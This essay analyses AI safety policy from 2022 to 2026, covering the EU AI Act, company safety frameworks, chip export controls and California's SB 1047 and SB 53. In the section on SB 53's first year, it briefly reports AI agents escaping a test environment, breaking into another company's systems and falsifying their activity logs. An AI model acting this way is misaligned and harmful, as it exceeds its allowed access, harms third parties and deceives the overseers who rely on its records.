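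ChatGPT made the gap much harder to defend. In June 2023 the European Parliament added specific duties for the developers of large models. France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these with self-regulation that November, partly to protect young European AI companies. The final deal in December set light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for those with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

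Leicht says that safety advocates concentrated on getting general-purpose models into the act. The advocates had an easier task than American supporters of licensing, because the EU was going to pass an AI law anyway and they only had to change what it covered. No single early document contains the rules that emerged, and national governments, members of parliament and companies all rewrote them during the negotiations.

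The act left open what a company had to do in practice. Independent experts worked with about a thousand participants for almost a year to draft a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and sets out how companies should assess dangers, when they should bring in outside evaluators and what they should report. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the act.

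The duties took effect in August 2025 and were still in force at the end of the year. But the Commission couldn't fine anyone under them until August 2026, so nobody yet knew how well they would work against a company that resisted.

### Company safety frameworks

In a company safety framework, a developer says which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Such frameworks weren't on Muehlhauser's list. Anthropic published the first well-known example in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release, drawing on the work of a testing group now called METR. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks.

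Governments then turned the voluntary practice into a duty. The EU's code requires its signatories to write a framework and follow it. In September 2025 California adopted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish theirs. Legislators could see how existing frameworks worked, and companies that already had one found it hard to argue that writing one was impossible. The leading companies also had a reason to want their competitors to face the same duty. The disadvantage is that a company can still decide, within limits, how much risk is too much.

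By December 2025, the California duty faced a possible federal challenge. President Trump's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the duty still stood at the end of the year.

An idea that nobody had prepared in advance went from a company's web page to two sets of legal rules in less than three years. This counts against the view that advocates must finish their proposals before a window opens. But the window for AI policy stayed open for years, and a crisis lasting only a few weeks might not leave enough time to invent anything.

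### The chip controls of October 2022

The American government adopted one of its most important AI policies before ChatGPT was released. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The department acted under existing export law, with no vote in Congress and no public campaign beforehand.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that Matheny founded at Georgetown University in 2019, did much of the groundwork. Its researchers published detailed studies of the chip industry, including analyses of which machines and parts China couldn't make itself. One of the researchers, Saif Khan, later worked on technology policy at the White House. In 2021, a national commission on AI that included Matheny also recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

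Matheny worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022. The Washington Examiner obtained documents showing that he brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities (*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, 2026). The news site Semafor later called Buchanan one of the key architects of the controls. Because they or their former colleagues now held the relevant jobs, these people didn't have to persuade an official to read a think-tank report.

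The Washington Examiner warns against concluding that CSET or its main funder, Open Philanthropy, dictated the policy, since donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan says he answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The first Trump administration had already used export rules against the Chinese company Huawei and pressed the Netherlands not to sell China the most advanced chipmaking machines, so officials in both parties knew chips were a weak point for China. CSET's studies may have mattered more in choosing which products to restrict than in deciding whether to restrict them.

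That choice still caused arguments inside the government. In *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, recalls that the White House wanted to restrict more items than his department did.

The controls were costly for industry. Nvidia warned investors in August 2022 that new licence requirements could cost it about $400 million in sales in a single quarter. Officials can therefore adopt a policy despite high costs if they regard it as a matter of national security and already have the power to act. Few domestic AI safety proposals meet both conditions.

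The Biden administration tightened the controls in 2023 and 2024. The Trump administration withdrew a January 2025 rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world, but it kept the basic restrictions on China. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. The 2022 policy had lasted more than three years by then, though in a weaker form.

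### How much of Muehlhauser's list governments adopted

Muehlhauser left the chip controls off his list because the United States had already adopted them. For each of his twelve ideas, the table gives the closest match anywhere in the world by the end of 2025.

| Idea | Closest match by the end of 2025 | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on frontier models | US rule of January 2025, withdrawn in May before companies had to comply | Briefly |
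| Security features on advanced chips | Bills in Congress | No |
| Tracking chips and licensing large clusters | Reporting of clusters under Biden's order, without licences | Partly, then revoked |
| Tracking and licensing frontier models | Reporting under Biden's order and notification in the EU, without licences | Partly |
| Information security for frontier models | EU AI Act | Yes |
| Testing, some of it independent | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes |
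| Funding for alignment and evaluation research | British and American grants | Yes |
| Funding for defensive security research | American prize competition for AI that finds and fixes software flaws | Yes |
| Antitrust exemption for work on safety | None | No |
| Incident reporting | EU AI Act and SB 53 | Yes |
| Clearer liability for AI harms | EU product liability directive of 2024, which covers software | Yes, from December 2026 |
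| Rapid shutdown of large clusters | None | No |

By this count, governments adopted six of the ideas, adopted three partly or briefly, and did not adopt the other three. A stricter judge might count only four as adopted, because governments already paid for security research before 2023 and the liability directive will apply only to products sold from December 2026.

Muehlhauser wrote his list for the United States, but at the end of 2025 only the two funding ideas were in place at the federal level. Almost all the binding rules were European. The EU began work on them before his post, and there is no evidence that its negotiators used it. The count therefore measures how well the list anticipated later policy, not how much it influenced that policy.

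The ideas that governments did not adopt had less support. No existing regulator could simply order new security features for chips or emergency switches for data centres, and engineers would have had to develop some of the technology first. The antitrust exemption would have required less, but it had no prominent advocate.

### The orphaned policies

The antitrust idea also appears in Green-Lowe's 2025 catalogue of eleven "orphaned" policies. He thought these were good ideas but, as far as he knew, nobody had worked them out properly or taken them to the people who could adopt them. The others include a promise by AI companies to share extraordinary profits, compulsory insurance, a crisis hotline between countries, visas for AI researchers and a ban on some autonomous weapons.

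Competing companies may fear antitrust prosecution if they meet to agree on safety standards. In 2021, researchers proposed a waiver in which the Justice Department would promise not to prosecute companies for doing so. Four years later, Green-Lowe knew of no draft letter that the head of the antitrust division could sign, and nobody had asked for a signature. He doubted that companies were that afraid of prosecution, but thought a waiver would at least take away an excuse.

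Insurance needs much more work. A law could make frontier developers insure themselves against the harm their models cause, which would give insurers a reason to check how careful the developers are. But someone has to decide how much cover to require, how large the deductible can be, which harms count, and who pays if an enormous claim bankrupts the insurer. Green-Lowe's own organisation supported compulsory insurance but never found a satisfactory figure for the minimum cover.

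One reader replied that there should be far more ideas than drafts, because some promising policies turn out to be useless or harmful. He quickly judged that only three or four of the eleven were clearly good. Green-Lowe accepted that most ideas should drop out before anyone drafts them, but complained that the field spent much more time discussing ideas in general than choosing a few and writing them up.

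His catalogue can't show that missing detail kept these policies from passing, because he chose them for lacking it and didn't compare them with similar ideas that had complete drafts. He also names a paper he considers detailed enough, the Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*. It has a budget, staff numbers, an administrative home and a step-by-step plan for handling reports that an AI system has dangerous abilities. Congress didn't act on it. The paper warned that the next administration might overturn the reporting rules in Biden's order, which then happened.

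### What separated the used from the unused

Detail helped most when an official was already looking for it. Matheny's proposal became far more useful between March and June 2023, when a statute and a number were added to it. But a government that has decided to act can pay people to fill in the details later. The EU decided to regulate general-purpose models before it knew how, and Britain announced its taskforce without a public blueprint for an institute.

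Nearly every successful proposal had a champion in government. Two senators from opposing parties championed licensing too, along with the head of the best-known AI company. They could hold hearings and keep the idea in the news, but they couldn't create an agency by themselves. Reed had the president's authority behind him, and the order didn't need a vote.

The other proposals were used largely because they placed little burden on industry. The American reporting rule initially covered no known general-purpose model, companies could decline to work with the testing institutes, and the leading developers had written safety frameworks before any law required them. The exceptions were the chip controls, which officials defended on national security grounds, and the European rules, which were part of a much larger bill that most of the EU's institutions wanted to pass.

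Insiders mattered most for the chip controls and the reporting rule. Both policies involved people who had moved between think tanks and the White House, knew which legal powers were available, and could work on the text before the public saw it. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of insiders from the other factors, especially since the same group of people worked on both policies.

An outside group can still find out which official already has the power to adopt its policy and write a draft for that official. This takes less work than building a majority in Congress, and in 2023 it worked faster, though the result was easier to undo.

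## Did the failed SB 1047 campaign help later laws to pass?

On September 29, 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have been the first American law aimed at catastrophes caused by frontier models. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator and backed by two of the same groups. This is the clearest case in AI policy of a lost campaign followed by a law. It is harder to establish whether SB 1047 helped SB 53 to pass, and the earlier bill may even have delayed the later one.

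### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some expensive modifications of those models. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

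Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan explaining how it would test for critical harms. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent those harms, and couldn't have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing them. Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence cases, and a court could apply it by comparing a company's precautions with those of its competitors.

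SB 1047 would have required developers to have an outside auditor check their compliance every year from 2026, and to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. Companies renting out very large computing clusters would have had to find out who their customers were and whether they planned to train a covered model. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved yearly updates to the computing thresholds.

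SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue for damages, or for penalties if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. Since a covered model cost over $100 million to train, the maximum was always more than $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

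### Sponsors, opponents and amendments

In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they help write it and organise support. SB 1047 had three sponsors, who issued a joint statement on the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024). The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also supported the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

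OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed SB 1047, as Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom calling the risks hypothetical. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the bill would discourage companies from releasing models that anyone can download and modify, because they might be held responsible for what other people did with the models.

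Wiener made large concessions before the final vote. Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes the original bill's "positive safety determination", meaning that the developer reasonably believed its model had no hazardous capability and wouldn't come close to having one. The final bill required only reasonable care. The spring version would also have created a state office to oversee developers, which Wiener replaced with the nine-member board in August. He also removed most of the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred.

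Anthropic had asked for several of Wiener's concessions. It then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. OpenAI remained opposed. The concessions alienated some people who had been sympathetic. Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), who run a nonprofit called the Transparency Coalition and had admired the bill's main ideas, complained that lobbyists had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog".

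SB 1047 still passed comfortably, by 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. A year later, SB 53 passed the Senate by almost the same vote, 29 to 8. The legislature was never the main obstacle, so any account of the later success has to explain why Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047.

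### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He accepted that a California-only law might be justified, especially if Congress did nothing. His main objection was that the bill chose which models to regulate by their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

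Wiener replied that the veto message criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. The two criticisms do call for different bills, because a governor worried about small models would want wider coverage, while one worried about strict standards for basic functions would want lighter duties.

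Newsom signed SB 53 even though it didn't address the main complaint in his SB 1047 veto message. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and also doesn't consider where a model is used. It concentrates even more on the biggest developers, because most of its duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The veto message's main complaint was therefore a poor guide to designing a new bill.

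### From the veto to SB 53

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced a group of experts to advise on rules for frontier models. Li, one of SB 1047's best-known academic critics, was one of its three leaders. The others were Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who was then running the Carnegie Endowment.

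Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the group had finished. The bill included two of the less controversial parts of SB 1047: protection for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0 in May.

The experts published their final report in June. Its motto was "trust but verify", and it recommended reporting of serious incidents, whistleblower protection, outside assessment and more openness about companies' safety practices. On July 9 Wiener expanded SB 53 to require transparency from the largest companies. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presents the new provisions as an application of the report.

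Legislators then weakened the bill again between late August and September 5, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025). They removed independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and narrowed the duty to report stolen model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The July version would have required developers to report any theft that could create a safety risk, but the final law requires a report only if somebody dies or is injured.

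At least one amendment made the bill stricter. After a committee member asked why a catastrophe had to involve a hundred casualties, legislators lowered the figure to 50. Wiener's spokesman said the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics. Wiener's office couldn't say who had asked for which change, and Wiener didn't remember many of the details.

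### What Wiener dropped, kept and added

The table compares the final SB 1047 with the law Newsom signed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers using over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Kept, narrower |
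| Safety plan | Published with redactions; attorney general can see the full text | Published with redactions; no similar right of access | Kept, weaker |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | No such duty or ban | Dropped |
| Audits | Independent, every year | None required | Dropped |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | None required | Dropped |
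| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the emergency services office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if life is in danger | Kept, narrower |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, including contractors and some advisers | Employees who work on serious safety risks | Kept, narrower |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation | Reduced |
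| Oversight board | Nine members | None | Dropped |
| Cluster operators | Must check large customers | No duties | Dropped |
| Report on each new model | Signed compliance statement to the attorney general | Public report, with risk assessments from large developers | Added |
| Risks from internal use | No regular summaries | Summaries to the state, normally every three months | Added |

The two additions matter because a company may use its most capable models internally for months before the public can use them. SB 53 also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own published safety plan, so a company that promises less in its plan runs less risk of a fine.

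The whistleblower protections became so narrow, covering only employees in safety roles, that Winshell (2025) titled an investigation *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Other employees keep whatever rights they have under general California law.

Much of the wording of SB 53 comes from SB 1047, the vetoed bill. The definitions of artificial intelligence and of a model weight are nearly identical, and both bills exclude harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere. The work of drafting SB 1047 was still useful after the veto. A group that had already drafted a bill would have had the same benefit without the campaign.

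### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. It was considerably stronger than the bill California adopted three months later. According to the San Francisco Public Press, companies had to report even events that created only a potential for serious harm, state officials could read most redacted parts of safety plans, and fines could reach $30 million for repeat offences. The act also covered some models derived from larger ones. Like SB 1047, it prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

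Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended act uses much of the text of California's SB 53 and its $500 million revenue test. Legislators dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, much shorter than California's, and added an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers.

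Illinois has since adopted a law of the same kind. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Whether the sponsors learned from the defeat

Campaigners would like to think that Wiener and his sponsors learned which provisions of SB 1047 drew too much opposition. If so, we would expect SB 53 to have omitted those provisions from the start, and it largely did. Its first version contained only two uncontroversial parts of SB 1047, and the July version still had no shutdown requirement, no oversight board and no duty of reasonable care. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, it said it had carefully considered the lessons of SB 1047.

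But the July version included audits and a $10 million fine, and legislators removed or reduced both within two months. Wiener may have included them to give away in negotiations. If not, he and his sponsors still had part of the lesson to learn in 2025. Bores and Gounardes had watched SB 1047 fail and wrote a strong bill anyway, which Hochul then had them weaken. If the veto showed what a governor would accept, they either missed this or thought a strong bill was worth trying again.

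The campaign produced information that would have been hard to get by drafting a bill quietly. Companies had little reason to explain in detail what they couldn't accept until they faced a bill that would impose it. By the end of August 2024, Wiener had Anthropic's requested changes, OpenAI's refusal and registered objections from 165 companies and organisations. Much of this concerned how each provision would affect the companies, not what Newsom would sign. Newsom's veto message was a poor guide to that, and his staff seem to have given a better one in the negotiations over SB 53.

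### Whether the expert report supplied the plan

Wiener added the transparency rules about three weeks after the report came out, which suggests that the report influenced them. In the official bill analysis, *SB 53* (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025), the sponsors match four main parts of the bill (safety plans, reports on new models, incident reports and whistleblower protections) to passages in the report.

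However, the report wasn't a shelf-ready proposal because, as the sponsors admitted, it endorsed no specific legislation. A legislator who wanted to act on it still had to write definitions, choose an agency and set penalties. Wiener already had many of the definitions from SB 1047. The cost estimate came from the California Department of Justice, which expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year to enforce an earlier version of SB 53.

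Legislators also ignored the report when it was inconvenient. The law omits outside audits, which the San Francisco Public Press calls one of the report's top recommendations. So the report's influence can explain what went into the July bill, but not why the final law was weaker.

The report by Newsom's experts may have helped SB 53 most by making it politically easier for him to sign. He had rejected SB 1047 for lacking an empirical basis, but SB 53 cited his own experts, one of whom had opposed the earlier bill, so he could sign it without admitting that he had been wrong. No public document shows that he reasoned this way, but it would explain why he tolerated a computing threshold he had strongly criticised a year before.

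Under this explanation, the failed campaign also deserves some of the credit. Newsom set up the group in response to SB 1047, and he would have had much less reason to ask for a report if the bill had died quietly in committee. The sponsors based their next attempt on that report, although nobody seems to have planned it this way.

### Whether conditions had changed

SB 53 met far less opposition in 2025 than SB 1047 had. The official analysis of SB 53 lists eight opposing organisations, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, compared with 165 for SB 1047. Anthropic, which had cautiously approved of SB 1047, endorsed SB 53. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state law, and the final text allows something similar for federal rules on incident reporting.

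Most of this could be a response to a weaker bill. A company that opposed audits and liability in 2024 could keep quiet about a bill without them and still oppose both. Showing that companies had become friendlier would require evidence that they accepted in 2025 something they had fought in 2024.

Voluntary safety frameworks made SB 53 easier to defend. Its sponsors argued that it required little more than companies already did, and the legislature stated in the law that the major developers had made such frameworks an industry practice. But Wiener could have made much of the same argument for SB 1047, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks by May 2024, four months before the veto. Meta and xAI did not publish theirs until 2025.

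Federal policy changed more. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he could point to work at the federal AI Safety Institute, and President Trump hadn't yet revoked Biden's reporting rule. Newsom had written that a state law might be warranted "absent federal action by Congress", and a year later Congress still hadn't acted. In his statement on signing a later bill, he said California was "pressing the federal government to act on national standards".

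Comparing other bills in New York and California is a rough way to separate the effect of these conditions from the effect of SB 1047's content. The RAISE Act was a strong bill in 2025, when conditions were supposedly better, and New York's Democratic governor still insisted on weakening it. California had mild AI bills in 2024, when conditions were worse, and Newsom signed more than a dozen of them in the month before he vetoed SB 1047. One required developers to publish information about the data they used to train generative AI. In both years, governors accepted transparency requirements but resisted liability, large fines and bans on release.

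These comparisons suggest that the content of SB 53 mattered more than the year, although they involve two governors, and a law about training data doesn't raise the same fears as one about catastrophe. The report helped to make that content respectable, and federal inaction gave Newsom another reason to sign.

### Did the campaign cost a year?

If SB 53 passed mainly because of its content, the SB 1047 campaign may have delayed regulation. Wiener could have introduced a transparency bill in February 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published safety frameworks, the computing threshold was in Biden's executive order, and Newsom was willing to sign disclosure laws. Such a bill might have taken effect in January 2025, a year before SB 53 did. On this view, the sponsors spent 2024 on a bill that failed, then returned with the one they should have written first. The campaign also left its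 opponents better organised.

The sponsors can reply that some opposition would have appeared anyway, since business groups opposed SB 53 even after the late amendments. They can also argue that the first bill changed what people regarded as moderate. In September 2025, Wiener told a Republican Assembly member that SB 53 was "very light touch", which was easier to believe after SB 1047. Even the Transparency Coalition, whose founders had called the amended SB 1047 a lapdog, is listed as a supporter of the much milder SB 53.

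Passing a transparency law in 2024 might also have ended discussion of a larger one. Kingdon observed that policy windows close when officials feel they have dealt with a problem, and Newsom could have pointed to the small law whenever somebody asked for more. But SB 53 may have the same effect now. When Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, asked in 2026 about the SB 1047 veto, the governor's spokeswoman answered that he had later signed SB 53.

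A better defence is that the sponsors had a real chance of winning. SB 1047 passed both chambers and needed only Governor Newsom's signature. Suppose, for illustration, that they thought he had a one in three chance of signing, and that losing would delay a mild law by a year. The expected gain is a third of the strong law's extra value, and the expected loss is two thirds of the value of a year of the mild law. Asking for the strong bill then makes sense if its extra value over its whole life is more than the value of two years of the mild law. Somebody who thinks that audits and liability would greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe should accept that gamble, but somebody who thinks they would mostly produce paperwork should not.

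This defends the decision to ask for the strong bill, but it doesn't show that losing was useful. The evidence that it was useful is the expert group, the reused text and the second bill's milder reputation. However, nobody tried a modest frontier bill in 2024, so nobody knows whether Newsom would have signed one. It seems more likely than not that he would have, but it is much less certain that the bill would have reached his desk without a more frightening one beside it.

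### The law's first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The San Francisco Public Press counted five companies that the law regulated when Newsom signed it: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. They have to publish safety plans and follow them, but the state sets no minimum standard for a plan. A company that followed a weak plan, disclosed its risk assessments and reported the required incidents could legally release a model that its own tests showed to be dangerous, unless another law prohibited it.

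The incident rules failed their first prominent test. In July 2026 OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to Mission Local, an official from California's emergency services office told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

The law covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and researchers found that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. But the law excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and the deception has to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The other categories all require actual harm, such as an injury, a death or a billion dollars of damage.

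Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. This is plausible, because the bill listed autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and the critical failure of technical controls, and it didn't require anyone to have been hurt. OpenAI could still have argued that the break-in didn't demonstrably increase the risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a sponsor of the bill, claimed more broadly that compulsory audits and other precautions would have helped to prevent such incidents, though that depends on how good the auditors would have been. A former OpenAI employee estimated that signing SB 1047 would have put state AI policy about two years ahead.

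Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they didn't regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna said that regulation belonged at the federal level. OpenAI did change its position. In August 2026 it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It proposed defining these incidents narrowly, as attempts to get past another company's security and reach its confidential information. This is some evidence for starting with a modest law, because a legislature can amend it quickly once a disaster shows what it lacks.

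There is little sign of enforcement so far. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident that month and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

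On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes claims that the company is a public nuisance and misled people about its safety, but mentions no claim under SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Those remedies could cost the company far more than a $1 million fine. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found.

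In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence for better laws, but accept that California still needs stronger evaluation and fuller incident reports. Their team included Cuéllar, who had helped lead the governor's expert group, so it wasn't entirely detached. The evidence will arrive slowly, because the emergency services office doesn't have to begin publishing its yearly incident summaries until January 2027. Those summaries will cover only incidents that companies had to report or that somebody reported voluntarily.

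## Did early campaigns create lasting opposition?

The companies, investors and academics who fought SB 1047 still had ties to one another after Governor Newsom vetoed it. In December 2024 Anton Leicht, a doctoral researcher who also worked for the AI policy think tank KIRA, argued that safety advocates had created much of this opposition themselves by demanding binding rules too soon. If he was right, advocates can avoid much of the resistance by waiting longer before they demand such rules, though they would only lose time if it would have come anyway.

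### Leicht's case against the first push

ChatGPT opened the policy window before most of the serious harms existed, so advocates asked for rules on technologies nobody had built yet, such as models that could help with a large cyberattack or escape their users' control. Leicht accepts that the evidence for these risks is strong, but doubts that it was a reason to seek laws straight away.

Justifying something as intrusive as restricting training runs requires describing a frightening future. Policy groups usually hedged, Leicht says, but the caveats were lost in short meetings and press coverage, and officials remembered the worst scenario. Some thought AI-assisted pathogens were a more urgent danger than the evidence justified. When later evidence suggested that the risk from the models of the time was limited, advocates who had relied on this example lost credibility they might need for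 a better-founded warning later. It is also hard to win support for rules about future dangers, because companies have to start complying immediately, while people don't notice the disasters that the rules prevent.

Advocates also inherited opponents from their allies. In Europe, when the whole AI Act seemed likely to fail, they defended it alongside civil society groups whose other demands were unpopular with business and the right. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, which made it easier to portray the bill's supporters as people who simply wanted less AI. When advocates asked for testing rules that the leading developers also liked, other critics accused them of helping those companies write their own regulations.

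Leicht expected the critics of SB 1047 to be more effective next time. Many had kept opposing the bill after Senator Wiener's concessions, and they now knew which arguments worked. He judged that the chances of a comprehensive safety law by 2028 were not obviously much better than if nobody had tried. Greater awareness of the risks was a benefit, but he thought moderate AI harms would probably have raised awareness anyway.

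He would have used the window to fund the AI safety institutes, write them into law and keep them away from contentious regulation. Governments would then have had their own experts to trust when the dangers became concrete.

This advice depends on AI becoming dangerous fairly gradually, with smaller incidents before the large ones. Leicht acknowledges that some serious scholars expect a sudden jump, and that his argument is less persuasive if they are right, since advocates would be saving their credibility for an opportunity that never comes. He adds that anyone who thought 2023 was the only chance to pass strong rules should, if anything, have pushed harder.

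### Green-Lowe's reply

Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, concedes that a defeat in California may persuade lawmakers elsewhere that the case for regulation is weak. But he doesn't think waiting would have avoided a fight. By his count, Amazon employed 126 federal lobbyists in 2024, Alphabet 90, Meta 65 and OpenAI 18. Most of those 299 people would have had their jobs even if nobody had campaigned for AI safety, because the companies also lobbied on copyright, electricity and privacy.

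A bill takes months to get through a legislature, but a public relations firm needs only a couple of weeks to prepare a campaign against it, so companies have time to fight any serious AI bill. Green-Lowe thinks that introducing a bill seems to cause opposition only because the opposition comes afterwards, and that introducing it two years later would just have delayed the opposition by two years.

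The lobbyist count measures the companies' capacity to lobby, but not how much of it they would have used on AI safety without SB 1047. A company with 65 lobbyists could assign one or 40 of them to AI safety, and Leicht claims that SB 1047 gave companies a reason to assign more. The bill also brought in investors and academics who weren't on anyone's lobbying staff.

Green-Lowe also argues that silence would have damaged advocates' credibility. If they had warned of catastrophe for years without proposing a law, people would have asked whether they meant it. If they had kept their fears to themselves, they would later have had to explain why. This is a good argument against saying nothing, but Leicht wasn't recommending silence. An advocate who spent 2023 asking Congress to fund a testing institute could hardly be accused of hiding the danger.

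Leicht's prediction did poorly in the next big test in California, SB 53. Far fewer organisations opposed this much weaker bill than had opposed SB 1047, which suggests that many of the earlier opponents objected to particular provisions and had not turned against AI safety laws in general.

### Did Biden's order turn Republicans against AI safety?

Green-Lowe is closer to Leicht on President Biden's executive order of October 2023. He thinks it was careless to push for an order that only one party supported. Under the order, companies could still have reported that a model seemed risky and then released it. Real protection needed further laws, and he thinks going around Congress made those harder to pass.

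Readers of Green-Lowe's essays disagreed about how much damage the order had done. One argued in 2025 that advocates had taken technocratic ideas to whoever was in power, and that the Biden administration had created lasting Republican opposition to a fairly neutral subject just by adopting some of them. Another thought Republicans opposed whatever Biden had supported, but only weakly, and pointed out that some were backing protection for AI whistleblowers that week. Green-Lowe mostly agreed with the second reader. The Republican staff he met in 2025 weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks, and were waiting to hear the Trump administration's position.

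Both accounts have some support. The Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and Trump did. But his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which mostly aimed to remove regulation, also gave the renamed AI Safety Institute the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks. The institute was linked to Biden too, so that link alone was probably not enough to turn the administration against a policy. The reporting rule that Trump cancelled was mandatory, while the tests were voluntary, so dislike of regulation explains the difference at least as well as dislike of Biden.

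### Thierer's learning period

Opponents of regulation also had proposals ready. Tech Policy Press' *Why both sides are right and wrong about a moratorium* traces the idea of a ban on new AI rules to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. In 2024 he proposed a "learning period" in which the industry could develop before lawmakers regulated it. His version would have blocked any new general-purpose AI regulator, the kind of body supporters of licensing were asking for.

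Thierer took the proposal to Congress's Joint Economic Committee in June 2024 (*Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, 2024). That September, a column in The Washington Times (2024) called for federal preemption modelled on the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, a three-year ban on internet access taxes that Congress later made permanent. The precedent was useful because it showed that Congress could stop states from acting even if it didn't write detailed rules itself.

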